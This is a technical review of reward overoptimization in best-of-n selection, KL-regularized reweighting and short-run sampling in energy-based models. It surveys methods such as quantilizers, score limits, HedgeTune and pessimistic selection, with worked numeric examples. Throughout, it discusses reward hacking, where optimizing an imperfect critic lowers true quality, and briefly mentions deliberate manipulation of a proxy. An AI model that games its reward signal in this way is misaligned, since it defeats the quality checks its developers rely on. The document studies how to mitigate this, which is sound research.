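*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar agent, which visits every state of its environment, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. If 1,000 states reach the threshold and at most 10 of them have corrupted rewards, the agent ends up in a corrupted state at most 1 percent of the time. An agent that chose the state with the highest observed reward might end up in a corrupted state every time.

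The order of tied outputs also matters here. Carey's definition allows any order among outputs with equal scores. In the four-output example, a 0.11-quantilizer takes all of E and another 1 percent of the base distribution from the outputs scoring 2. If C comes first among those, its probability rises from 1 percent to 9 percent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead shares the remaining probability among tied outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. C's probability is then only 0.3 percent, and the outputs scoring 2 keep the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

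According to MIRI, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. The bounds multiply, so choosing from the top eighth at each of two steps can make some pair of choices 64 times as likely as it would be without selection, whereas choosing once from the top eighth of all pairs can make it only 8 times as likely. If a system writes a 20-sentence answer and picks each sentence from the top half, the bound grows to about a million, but picking a complete answer from the top half keeps it at 2.

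### Policies that meet a target on average

Other researchers have designed agents that aim for a given value instead of the highest one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the user specifies acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measurements. One example is buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The agent works out which totals it can reach, then adjusts the remaining target after every step. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* covers the simplest case, in which the expected value of a single quantity must equal a given number. The algorithm guarantees this whenever the target is feasible.

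With a single measurement, Dima and colleagues' agent chooses one action freely, then mixes in another that pulls the average back towards the target. Suppose the target in the four-output example is an average score of 2. The agent can meet it exactly by freely choosing E and producing A half the time to compensate, which gives a quality of 0.2. It can also meet the target exactly by freely choosing C, which needs no compensation and gives a quality of 0.

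This is not a flaw in the method's intended use, where the measurements define the task rather than imperfectly estimate quality. A stopping rule based on a critic's average score does rely on an imperfect estimate, so it has this flaw.

Dima and colleagues suggest extra criteria for choosing among policies that meet the target. One is low variance, which would count against the mix of A and E, whose scores are always 1 or 3, but not against C, whose score never varies. Another is a low KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from human behaviour. With the base policy as the default, this would count heavily against C, whose divergence is 4.6, compared with 0.71 for the mix. A rule based on average scores would need both kinds of criterion to reject both C and the mix.

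### The smallest change that reaches a given average score

Many policies have an average score of 2, and one of them is closest to the base policy in KL divergence. It multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

P_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy score, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and t sets the average score to the desired value μ. To see why this is the closest, take any other distribution P with the same average score. Splitting the logarithm of P/π₀ into the logarithms of P/P_t and P_t/π₀ gives

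KL(P‖π₀) = KL(P‖P_t) + tμ − log Z

The last two terms are the same for every P with average score μ. The first term is never negative and is zero only when P equals P_t.

In the example, an average score of 2 requires exp(t) = √6, or about 2.45. The reweighted policy produces A 31 percent of the time, B or C 38 percent and E 31 percent. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.24, the smallest that reaches the reference score. Its quality is still slightly lower than the base policy's, 0.38 compared with 0.393, because it triples the probability of E.

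The factor depends only on the score, so reweighting keeps the mix of B and C unchanged. But an unchanged mix is not enough to guarantee quality if the rule controls only the average score. Among policies that preserve the mix and have an average score of 2, quality ranges from 0.2, when every score is 1 or 3, to 0.68, when every score is 2. Limiting individual scores therefore gives much more control over quality than limiting their average.

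If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β reached its optimum, it would apply the same reweighting, with t = 1/β, and so preserve the mix of outputs at each score. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and its updates to the model's parameters can change the mix.

One can separate the two kinds of change:

KL(P‖π₀) = KL between the score distributions + average KL within each score

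*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this identity to a policy that keeps the mix unchanged, so the second term is zero. For the policy that always produces C, the total is 4.6. The shift in scores accounts for 1.2, and the change from mostly B to only C accounts for the remaining 3.4. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move away from its starting point without raising either the proxy or the gold score, which is one reason they distrust KL as a measure of optimization.

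The second term gives trained policies a weaker guarantee. If quality lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that changes in the mix of outputs at each score can alter expected quality by at most √(W/2), where W is the average KL divergence within each score. This limit is 0.1 when W = 0.02, but it reaches 1 when W = 2, and from there it rules out no possible change in quality. Stiennon and colleagues' final policy has a total KL divergence of 14, so the shift in scores would have to account for more than 12 of that for the limit to fall below 1.

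### When a limit can only lower quality

When outputs are selected from a fixed policy, whether a score limit helps depends on how m(s), the average quality of outputs with score s, changes as s rises. If m(s) never falls, a limit can only lower average quality or leave it unchanged.

This happens when the critic's errors are ordinary random noise. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Then, as Gao and colleagues show,

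m(s) = average quality + (s − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction at the end is always positive, so this kind of noise can flatten the slope but never make it negative. The formula also holds approximately for non-normal errors if they fall within a very narrow range.

Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so each extra point of score adds half a point of expected quality. The best of 1,000 outputs scores about 4.6 on average and has an expected quality of 2.3. If the median reference score is 2, the exclusion rule selects outputs scoring just under 2, with an expected quality of about 1.0. The clipping rule picks at random from all outputs scoring above 2, with an expected quality of about 1.3. Both limits lose much of the improvement without preventing any harm, because expected quality keeps rising with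 the score in this example.

Gao and colleagues' measured curves turn downward, so their critics' errors cannot all have been of this kind. But noise of this kind may still be the main problem when optimization is weak. *Embedded Agency* argues that a proxy tends to fail in different ways as optimization increases, first through selection for noise, then through breakdowns at extreme values, and finally through deliberate manipulation of the proxy. A critic that matches the normal formula at n = 10 may therefore behave quite differently at n = 10,000.

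### When the highest scores are worthless

Errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Extreme scores then come mostly from extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the base policy's average as the threshold rises.

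Suppose half of all outputs have quality +1 and half have quality −1, and each score is quality plus an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x of at least 1. To score above 10, a good output needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 11. These errors have probabilities 1/81 and 1/121, so a score above 10 raises the chance that an output is good only from 50% to about 60%.

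| Threshold | Average quality above it, heavy-tailed error | Average quality above it, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The normal error here has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the heavy-tailed error, discarding outputs that score above 3 raises the average quality of those scoring above 2 from 0.80 to 0.88.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that the damage is very weak with normal errors, but that with power-law errors the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal. The paper suggests that when errors have thick tails, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. At 0.7, the formula exceeds 1, so any selection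 could be counterproductive. This looks too strict for the critics that Gao and colleagues tested, since the average gold score generally kept rising well beyond n = 2.

The halting rule is especially vulnerable to heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, some policy reaches it while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy in KL divergence. Such a policy makes outputs with enormous scores slightly more common and changes little else. If one output in 1,000 scores 2,000 and the rest score 0, the average is 2. A rule that halted on the median score would not have this weakness.

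Current reward models do not seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. If 1 percent of outputs were the best sequence they found, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. However, they could not search every possible sequence, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

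If errors are light-tailed, random noise alone cannot explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the features the critic overrates are themselves bad. They also show that independence is hard to do without. In their counterexample, quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic scores outputs perfectly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, in which case it adds normal noise with variance 4. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the noisily scored outputs, so expected quality can never rise above 1, however high the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, since the better of these outputs need less luck to pass.)

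The result is worse if the critic is noisy only for outputs with quality between −2 and −1. Expected quality then approaches −1 as the threshold rises, well below the base policy's average of 0. Human ratings of high-scoring base outputs would reveal the problem, but the shape of the score distribution and a check of average error would not, because this critic's errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Finding outputs to rate takes more draws at higher scores, about 10,000 for a one-in-10,000 score.

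## Best-of-n selection with a limit on the score

With a fixed base policy, a rule that selects by score alone can change quality only by changing the scores of the outputs it selects. Its effect depends on where the threshold τ lies and how many draws the rule needs to reach it.

### Four selection algorithms

A developer can apply the threshold in at least four ways.

1. Accept the first sample that reaches the threshold. Draw outputs one at a time and return the first that scores at least τ.

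2. Take the best sample below the threshold. Draw n outputs, discard any that score above τ, and return the highest-scoring one left. This is the exclusion rule.

3. Take the nearest sample. Draw n outputs and return the one whose score is closest to τ. This is the target rule.

4. Resample to match the reference score distribution. Draw outputs one at a time and accept each with a probability that depends on its score, so that the accepted scores have the same spread as the reference scores.

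If the first algorithm is limited to n draws and returns the highest-scoring output when none reaches τ, its results have exactly the same distribution as best-of-n with clipped scores, but it needs fewer draws on average. For example, if 5 percent of base outputs reach τ, the algorithm with n = 100 needs about 20 draws on average, while best-of-100 always needs 100.

Suppose scores are divided into four bands. From lowest to highest, the bands contain 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the base policy's scores and 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent of the reference scores. To match the reference scores, the fourth algorithm must make the top band 6 times as common, the largest increase of the four. It therefore accepts every output from that band, 44 percent from the next, 11 percent from the next and 3 percent from the lowest. Overall, it accepts one draw in 6. If only 0.1 percent of base outputs fell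 into the top band, it would accept one draw in 300.

| Algorithm | If no sample qualifies | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| First to reach τ | Return the best seen, or keep drawing | 1/q on average, where q is the chance of reaching τ |
| Best below τ | Draw again, or return an ordinary base output | About 3/p for a 95 percent chance of a score in a band just below τ that has base probability p |
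| Nearest to τ | Cannot happen | About 3/p for a band around τ |
| Resampling | Return an ordinary base output | The largest ratio of reference to base frequency, on average |

A threshold that is too high has almost no effect. If one base output in 10,000 reaches τ, a batch of 100 contains one only 1 percent of the time. In the other 99 percent of batches, the first three algorithms all return the highest-scoring output, just as ordinary best-of-100 does. If the threshold is so low that 90 percent of base outputs score above τ, exclusion picks from the lowest-scoring tenth, and 35 percent of batches of 10 contain no output it can pick.

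Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, study the first algorithm as a way to save computing. Their threshold is the score at which the expected gain from another draw equals the cost c of making it:

E[max(score − τ, 0)] = c

If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a penalty of 0.05 per draw gives a threshold of τ = 3.0 and about 20 draws, and a penalty of 0.01 gives τ = 4.6 and about 100 draws. Lowering the penalty therefore raises the threshold, which does not protect against an unreliable critic.

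Kalayci and colleagues also found that a single threshold does not work across prompts, because the median score varied greatly among the 100 prompts they examined. So they compare each output with the 99th percentile of the model's own scores on that prompt. Their method matched the proxy score of best-of-n with 15 to 35 percent fewer draws, but they did not measure true quality. The variation between prompts supports giving each prompt its own reference score, as Rita and colleagues do.

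### The shapes that the quality curve can take

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, take a different approach, which is to limit the strength of selection instead of the score. They first convert each proxy score to its percentile u among the base policy's outputs, so that the median score becomes 0.5. Let Q(u) be the average true quality at percentile u. Best-of-n then has an expected quality of

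V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ moves weight towards the top percentiles as n grows.

Khalaf and colleagues argue that V(n) has at most one turning point, which leaves only the four shapes mentioned earlier. They call a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". In their analysis, the shape depends on whether Q rises or falls at the lowest and highest percentiles.

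They state this result for any bounded measure of true quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose outputs have quality 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the critic's score and in the top 0.01 percent, and quality 0 everywhere else. Expected quality is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so it has two turning points. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a sounder version, in which expected quality V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q, the quality at each score. Stopping at the first decline is therefore guaranteed to find the best n only if Q has a single peak.

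### A score limit compared with a limit on n

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, true quality at percentile u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. Quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The expected quality of best-of-n selection is 0.19 at n = 1, rises to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 at n = 100.

They do not apply score limits to this example, but the formula makes this easy. When n is very large, the results depend on where the reference score falls among the base policy's scores.

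| Percentile of the threshold | Quality with exclusion | Quality with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 80th | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 90th | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 95th | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 99th | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A well-placed limit does better than the best choice of n. Even at n = 12, best-of-n sometimes returns an output from the unreliable top few percentiles or from well below the peak, while exclusion returns only outputs just under the threshold. But exclusion is more sensitive to the threshold than clipping is. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, exclusion does worse than tuned best-of-n, and at the 50th it does worse than no selection. Clipping at the 50th percentile still does better than no selection because it keeps the good outputs above the threshold.

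A developer cannot tell from the reference scores alone which row of the table applies. They can score a batch of base outputs to find the percentile of a demonstration's score, but they must measure true quality to learn that the peak is near the 92nd percentile.

### Soft selection and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also study two gentler variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0 every output is equally likely, and with a very large λ it becomes ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 5 and two outputs scoring 0.9 and 0.5, it picks the first 88 percent of the time.

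Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. When scores are percentiles, this closely approximates the exponential reweighting that gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the reweighting's at the same average score. A developer can therefore try different strengths of KL-penalized training by changing μ, without training a new model for each one.

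Each method has a setting (n, λ or μ) that controls how strongly it selects. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure chooses the value of that setting in four steps.

1. Collect a sample of outputs and obtain both a proxy score and a true-quality score for each.

2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.

3. Calculate how expected true quality would change with a slightly higher setting.

4. Find the setting at which that change is zero.

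For best-of-n, the last step means solving

∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the example above, the solution is n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5, which is exactly where the curve peaks.

HedgeTune's first step needs data on true quality, but only once for each critic. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these data from a language model used as a judge, or from a better reward model that takes too much compute to run on every output. A reference-score rule doesn't need these data, but one could also use them to detect a critic that lowers quality from the start, for which the best setting is n = 1.

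### Khalaf and colleagues' experiments

Their first experiment used 60,000 machine-written summaries of a single Reddit post. They took a reward model's scores as true quality and built a proxy that agreed with them except among the top-scoring summaries, where it reversed the order. Starting at around n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gained about 10 percent in true quality over ordinary best-of-n, even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent of summaries.

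The second experiment used critics with realistic errors. The base policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, stood in for true quality. The team trained 44-million-parameter critics on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM. They trained one set on clean labels and another with a random 25 percent of labels wrong, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Every critic scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

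Overoptimization was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Where best-of-n first raised quality and then lowered it, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached about the same peak and then stayed nearly flat as n grew. With some critics, quality fell from the first additional sample, and picking at random worked best. With a few others, quality fell or stayed flat at small and medium n, then rose at large n. In those cases, a limit that stopped selection early would have left quality at its low point.

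The practical lesson is that critics of the same size and design can produce quite different curves. The team left the late rises unexplained.

### When an ordinary score is already an error

Wahi also applies exponential reweighting to the five-output example. With critic A, which overrates two rare outputs, increasing the strength of the reweighting first raises true quality from 0.3085 to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398 at the strongest setting tested.

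Critic B gives its highest score, 0.90, to the worthless output that the base policy produces half the time, so even best-of-2 lowers true quality to 0.18.

A score of 0.90 is therefore the most common score for this base policy, and every output with that score is worthless. Exclusion worked with critic B in the earlier table only because the trusted example scored 0.05 less than the worthless output. If the trusted example had also scored 0.90, exclusion and the target rule would both have returned the worthless output whenever the batch contained one, and a larger batch would have been more likely to contain one.

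Limiting how far the output distribution can move does not solve the problem either. As a rough stand-in for changing a prompt, Wahi includes a method that can shift probabilities only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Its final true quality is 0.603 with critic A but only about 0.042 with critic B.

Errors can also go undetected at ordinary scores when answers are nearly tied. Suppose a judge gives almost the same score to ten answers, each of which has a 60 percent chance of being correct. Picking at random gives a correct answer 60 percent of the time. A critic that copies the judge but ranks wrong answers first among near-ties would give a correct one only when all ten are correct, which happens 0.6 percent of the time, yet the judge's score for the selected answer would barely change. Clipping creates ties on purpose, so a developer who uses it has to break them at random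 and not by the critic's original scores.

### Pessimistic selection

Other methods keep the highest scores but trust them less. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first work out why large n is dangerous. Let ε be the critic's root-mean-square error on base outputs, and let C measure how much a good comparison policy concentrates on outputs that are rare under the base policy. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, the gap in true quality between that policy and best-of-n is at most

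C/n + ε√n

As the number of draws grows, the first term falls because a good output is more likely to turn up, and the second rises because more of the critic's errors turn up too. Suppose a critic overrates one output in 2,500 by a full point and scores all the others correctly. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.02, but best-of-2,500 draws at least one overrated output 63 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow like ε√n in some cases.

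Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight of

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets the caution and the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights average 1. Each output becomes w times as likely as under the base policy. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, λ is about 0.55. Outputs scoring below 0.55 are impossible, and the highest-scoring outputs become about 4.5 times as likely. However many samples the developer draws, that factor does not grow.

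The algorithm samples from this distribution by rejection, the same technique used in resampling to match reference scores. It accepts each draw with a probability proportional to its weight, which takes about 4.5 draws on average in this example. If it accepts nothing within the allowed number of draws, it returns one more ordinary base output. For small β and scores between 0 and 1, the number of draws needed grows roughly as 1/β. Exponential reweighting can need about exp(1/β) draws, or about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

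Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using the language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples per question. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, with a 1.4-billion-parameter critic called OASST, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With a stronger 3-billion-parameter critic, the gains were almost identical, at 12.1 and 12.0 percent. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. These results use the best β for each case, so the pessimistic method, like HedgeTune, depends on a well-chosen setting.

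A pessimistic rule can also depend on an answer's text, not just its score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the critic's internal representation of typical base-model answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the proxy score as a penalty for unfamiliarity. They trained it only on answers to GSM8K questions, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table gives peak accuracy, in percent, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

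| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Critic minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the critic altogether worked best, which suggests that its scores hurt selection more than they helped.

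In one case, the critic ranked a long wrong answer to a question about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was probably large because the answer didn't follow the required format. A wrong answer in the right format might look familiar enough to avoid a large penalty.

Unlike a score limit, this approach can distinguish two outputs with the same score. It would not help with Wahi's critic B, because the worthless output there is also the most familiar one.

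### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

A fixed level of caution can waste good samples on prompts where the critic is reliable. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the level for each prompt using only the proxy scores. It scales each prompt's scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates how tightly they bunch near the top. In its model, the chance that an output scores within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.1, almost no outputs score within 0.1 of the maximum, while with κ = 10 about 79 percent do.

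Their method strongly favours the highest scores when κ is small, as soft best-of-n does, and moves towards Huang and colleagues' gentler weights when κ is large. The reasoning is that when many responses score near the top, strongly favouring the highest scores gains little extra score for the added risk from the critic's errors. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests, across a range of language models and critics.

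However, the proxy scores alone cannot show whether the top-scoring outputs are good. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 would change κ but not the ranking, so best-of-n would pick the same outputs. Gui and colleagues therefore measure the true quality of the top-ranked outputs directly, which requires labels.

### How often selection does harm

Gui and colleagues tested their approach on public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. The data included four base policies and a range of critics. They checked on half of the data whether the four top-ranked responses were worse on average than a typical response to the same prompt. If so, they used that half to choose a cap on n and tested it on the other half.

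Quality rarely declined, and only in code generation, so for most of these combinations a score limit could only have reduced the gains. The check reliably predicted where a limit would help, about as well as the critic's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers did.

In a separate test with 256 answers per question, accuracy did not clearly decline with any of four critics when the input included both the question and the answer. When one critic, Tulu, was given only the answers to MATH-500 questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The top 1 percent of answers by score were less accurate than the average answer. The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the input format mattered as well as the missing information.

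These results look more favourable than those of Huang et al. and Yu et al., but the tests differ. The largest declines in those two studies occurred with a small critic and hundreds or thousands of samples. Best-of-32 returns an output from the top 0.1 percent of scores only about 3 percent of the time, so it is a weak test for errors confined to that range. Gui et al. therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested.

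None of these teams set a limit from the scores of trusted examples, and no direct test of such a limit in best-of-n appears to exist. Running one on Khalaf and colleagues' data would take little extra work, since every response already has a proxy score and a gold score. A researcher would only need to score a trusted answer to each of the 800 prompts with the same critics, apply the four selection algorithms to the stored responses, and compare the resulting gold scores with the peaks that HedgeTune finds. The critics with noisy labels would be the most informative, because with some of them, quality falls from the first extra sample.

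## Short sampling runs in energy-based models

Some image generators already stop at about the score of trusted examples, although nobody sets a threshold. They use an energy-based model, which is a critic that rates whole images, and make a new image by raising the critic's score for it in a fixed number of small steps. After about 100 steps, the images look realistic and score about as well as real photographs. Running many more steps raises the scores further but makes the images look worse.

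### Energy and sampling

An energy-based model gives every possible output x a number U(x), its energy. Plausible outputs have low energy, so the proxy score is −U(x). The energies define a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

As before, Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z for images, but we don't need it to compare how likely two images are. An image whose energy is 2 points lower is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. In effect, p is an exponential reweighting of a base distribution in which all images are equally likely.

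Developers usually sample from p with Langevin dynamics, a kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which reaches a distribution through many small random moves. A run starts from some x, such as an image of random pixels, and repeats this update:

new x = x − (ε²/2) × (gradient of U at x) + ε × (standard normal noise)

The gradient term lowers the energy, the noise keeps the run from settling at a single point, and ε sets the step size. If ε is small and the run is long enough, the samples follow p. For images, this can take an impractical number of steps because a run tends to get stuck near the first kind of image it reaches. When the noise is weak, the procedure is close to plain gradient ascent on the score.

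### A training step

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way to train the energy function, in which each training step has four parts.

1. Draw a batch of real images.

2. Draw a batch of starting points, for example random noise, and run L Langevin steps from each one using the current energy function.

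3. For every parameter θ of the energy function, calculate the average of ∂U/∂θ over the real images and over the samples.

4. Move each parameter against the difference between the two averages, which lowers the energy of the real images and raises that of the samples.

If the samples followed p, this would be maximum likelihood training, which makes the real images as probable as possible. In practice L is usually far too small for the samples to follow p.

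A one-dimensional example shows what happens then. Suppose the data are numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and U(x) = Jx²/2, so that J is the only parameter. Each run starts from random numbers with variance 4 and takes 97 steps with ε = 0.1 (97 makes the answer a round number). The correct value is J = 1, which makes p the standard normal distribution, but the samples would then still have a variance of 2.14 after 97 steps. Training therefore raises J to 2, where the samples have a variance of 1. The energy is then x², so the mean energy equals the variance.

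| Steps in the run | Variance and mean energy of the samples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 1.78 |
| 97 (as in training) | 1.00 (same as the data) |
| 200 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

The energy function is wrong by a factor of two, yet the samples have exactly the right variance after 97 steps. In a longer run they bunch too tightly around zero, and their mean energy falls to half that of the data.

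This is a step-by-step version of a model that *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models* (Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues, 2023) solves exactly. The paper also shows that training can fail when runs are too short. If every run started at zero, the noise would add at most 0.01 to the variance per step, so no positive J could give a variance of 1 in fewer than 100 steps, and training with such short runs would diverge.

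*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) describes a similar overshoot in Boltzmann machines, energy-based models in which the energy depends on pairs of variables. With too few sampling steps per update, the weights grow beyond their correct values, though the theory predicts that they still point in the right direction.

### Realistic images from short runs, oversaturated ones from long runs

In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) deliberately used short sampling runs. Every run started from fresh random noise and took the same number of steps, between 5 and 100 depending on the experiment. After training, they kept the short run, which they call "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", as an image generator and no longer treated the energy function as a description of the data.

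The images were realistic by the standards of the time. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. With 100 steps, the method had an FID of 23.0 on faces and 44.2 on bedrooms, compared with 32.7 and 54.2 for DCGAN, an earlier image generator.

They also trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with sampling runs of different lengths. The last column below is the number of steps times the average size of the energy gradient along the run.

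| Steps per run | FID | Average gradient | Steps × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213.1 | 7.78 | 38.9 |
| 10 | 182.5 | 3.85 | 38.5 |
| 25 | 92.1 | 1.76 | 44.0 |
| 50 | 68.3 | 0.97 | 48.5 |
| 75 | 65.4 | 0.65 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 63.8 | 0.49 | 49.0 |

While the number of steps rises twentyfold, the product rises by only about a quarter. Training makes the energy function just steep enough for the run to cover the distance from random noise to a realistic image in the steps available. The run length is in this sense built into the critic, as J = 2 was in the example. (Longer runs are not the only reason for the better FID. The team added noise to the training images to keep training stable, and longer runs needed less of it.)

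When the team trained a model of faces with 100 steps and then sampled for longer, the colours became oversaturated. The *Anatomy* paper found the same problem in every earlier model of this kind that it examined. Long runs produced unrealistic images with far lower energy than real ones. In one test, even runs that started from real photographs of flowers ended in oversaturated images.

These results support part of the reasoning behind a reference-score limit. The critics rated real images sensibly, and images that scored far better than the real ones were bad.

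### Why short runs end at the data's score

Nijkamp and colleagues track training with a single quantity:

d = (mean energy of the data) − (mean energy of the samples)

The score is the negative of the energy, so d is also the average score of the samples minus that of the data. It is positive when the samples score better than the data on average.

Training pushes d back towards zero from either side. If d is negative, the runs have stopped short, and lowering the energy of real images while raising that of the samples makes the path between them steeper, so the next runs get further. If d is positive, the runs have overshot, and the same update makes the path flatter. The team found that d came close to zero after a few updates and then kept switching sign as long as training was stable.

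This happened whether or not the runs were long enough to sample correctly from p. A value of d near zero is therefore a sign of stable training but doesn't mean the energy function is right.

The halting rule keeps the critic fixed and adjusts the amount of optimization until the average scores match, whereas energy-based training makes them match by adjusting the critic for a fixed amount of optimization.

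### Agreement on millions of averages

When training converges, the update is zero for every parameter, so

average of ∂U/∂θ over the data = average of ∂U/∂θ over the samples

for each θ separately. Equal scores follow from a small part of this condition. The last layer of such a network usually computes the energy as a weighted sum of features:

U(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b

The derivative of U with respect to the weight w₁ is the feature h₁(x), so at convergence the data and the samples have the same average h₁. The same is true of every other feature, so the data and the samples also have the same average energy, and d = 0.

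The parameters in the earlier layers add many more conditions. The CIFAR-10 network in Nijkamp and colleagues' published code has about 2.8 million parameters. If its training converged fully, short-run samples would agree with real images on 2.8 million averages, one for each parameter, although many of these overlap. In practice, training only comes close to convergence. Agreement on these averages also doesn't make every image realistic, but it is a much stronger condition than agreement on one average score.

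Agoritsas and colleagues prove that the agreement holds only if the final samples come from the same process as in training, with the same update rule, the same distribution of starting points and the same number of steps. Their argument starts from the distribution of samples after k steps, which they write as

distribution after k steps = p + leftover

The leftover depends on the starting points and shrinks as k grows. Training sets the parameters so that the averages under p and the leftover together match the averages of the data. Changing the starting points or the length of the run after training changes the leftover but not the parameters, so the two no longer match the data.

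Stopping a run when its samples reach the data's mean energy does not ensure that they match the data's distribution. In a two-dimensional version of the earlier example, the data have a variance of 1 in each dimension. Training with the same 97-step runs gives U = x₁² + x₂², so the data have a mean energy of 2. From the usual start, with a variance of 4 in both dimensions, the samples reach that mean energy after 97 steps, and their variance in each dimension is 1, matching the data. If the run instead starts with variances of 9 and 1, the stopping rule ends it after 110 steps, when the mean energy reaches 2. The variances are then 1.43 and 0.56, so the samples are too spread out in the first dimension and too bunched in the second.

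### The best number of steps

Agoritsas and colleagues checked their prediction on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 150-step runs. Sampling for 150 steps gave a better FID than shorter or longer runs. A Boltzmann machine trained with 5-step runs on a simulated 7-by-7 magnet likewise reproduced the data's correlations best after 5 sampling steps. Earlier in training, the best sampling length can differ from the run length used in training, but it approaches that length as training converges.

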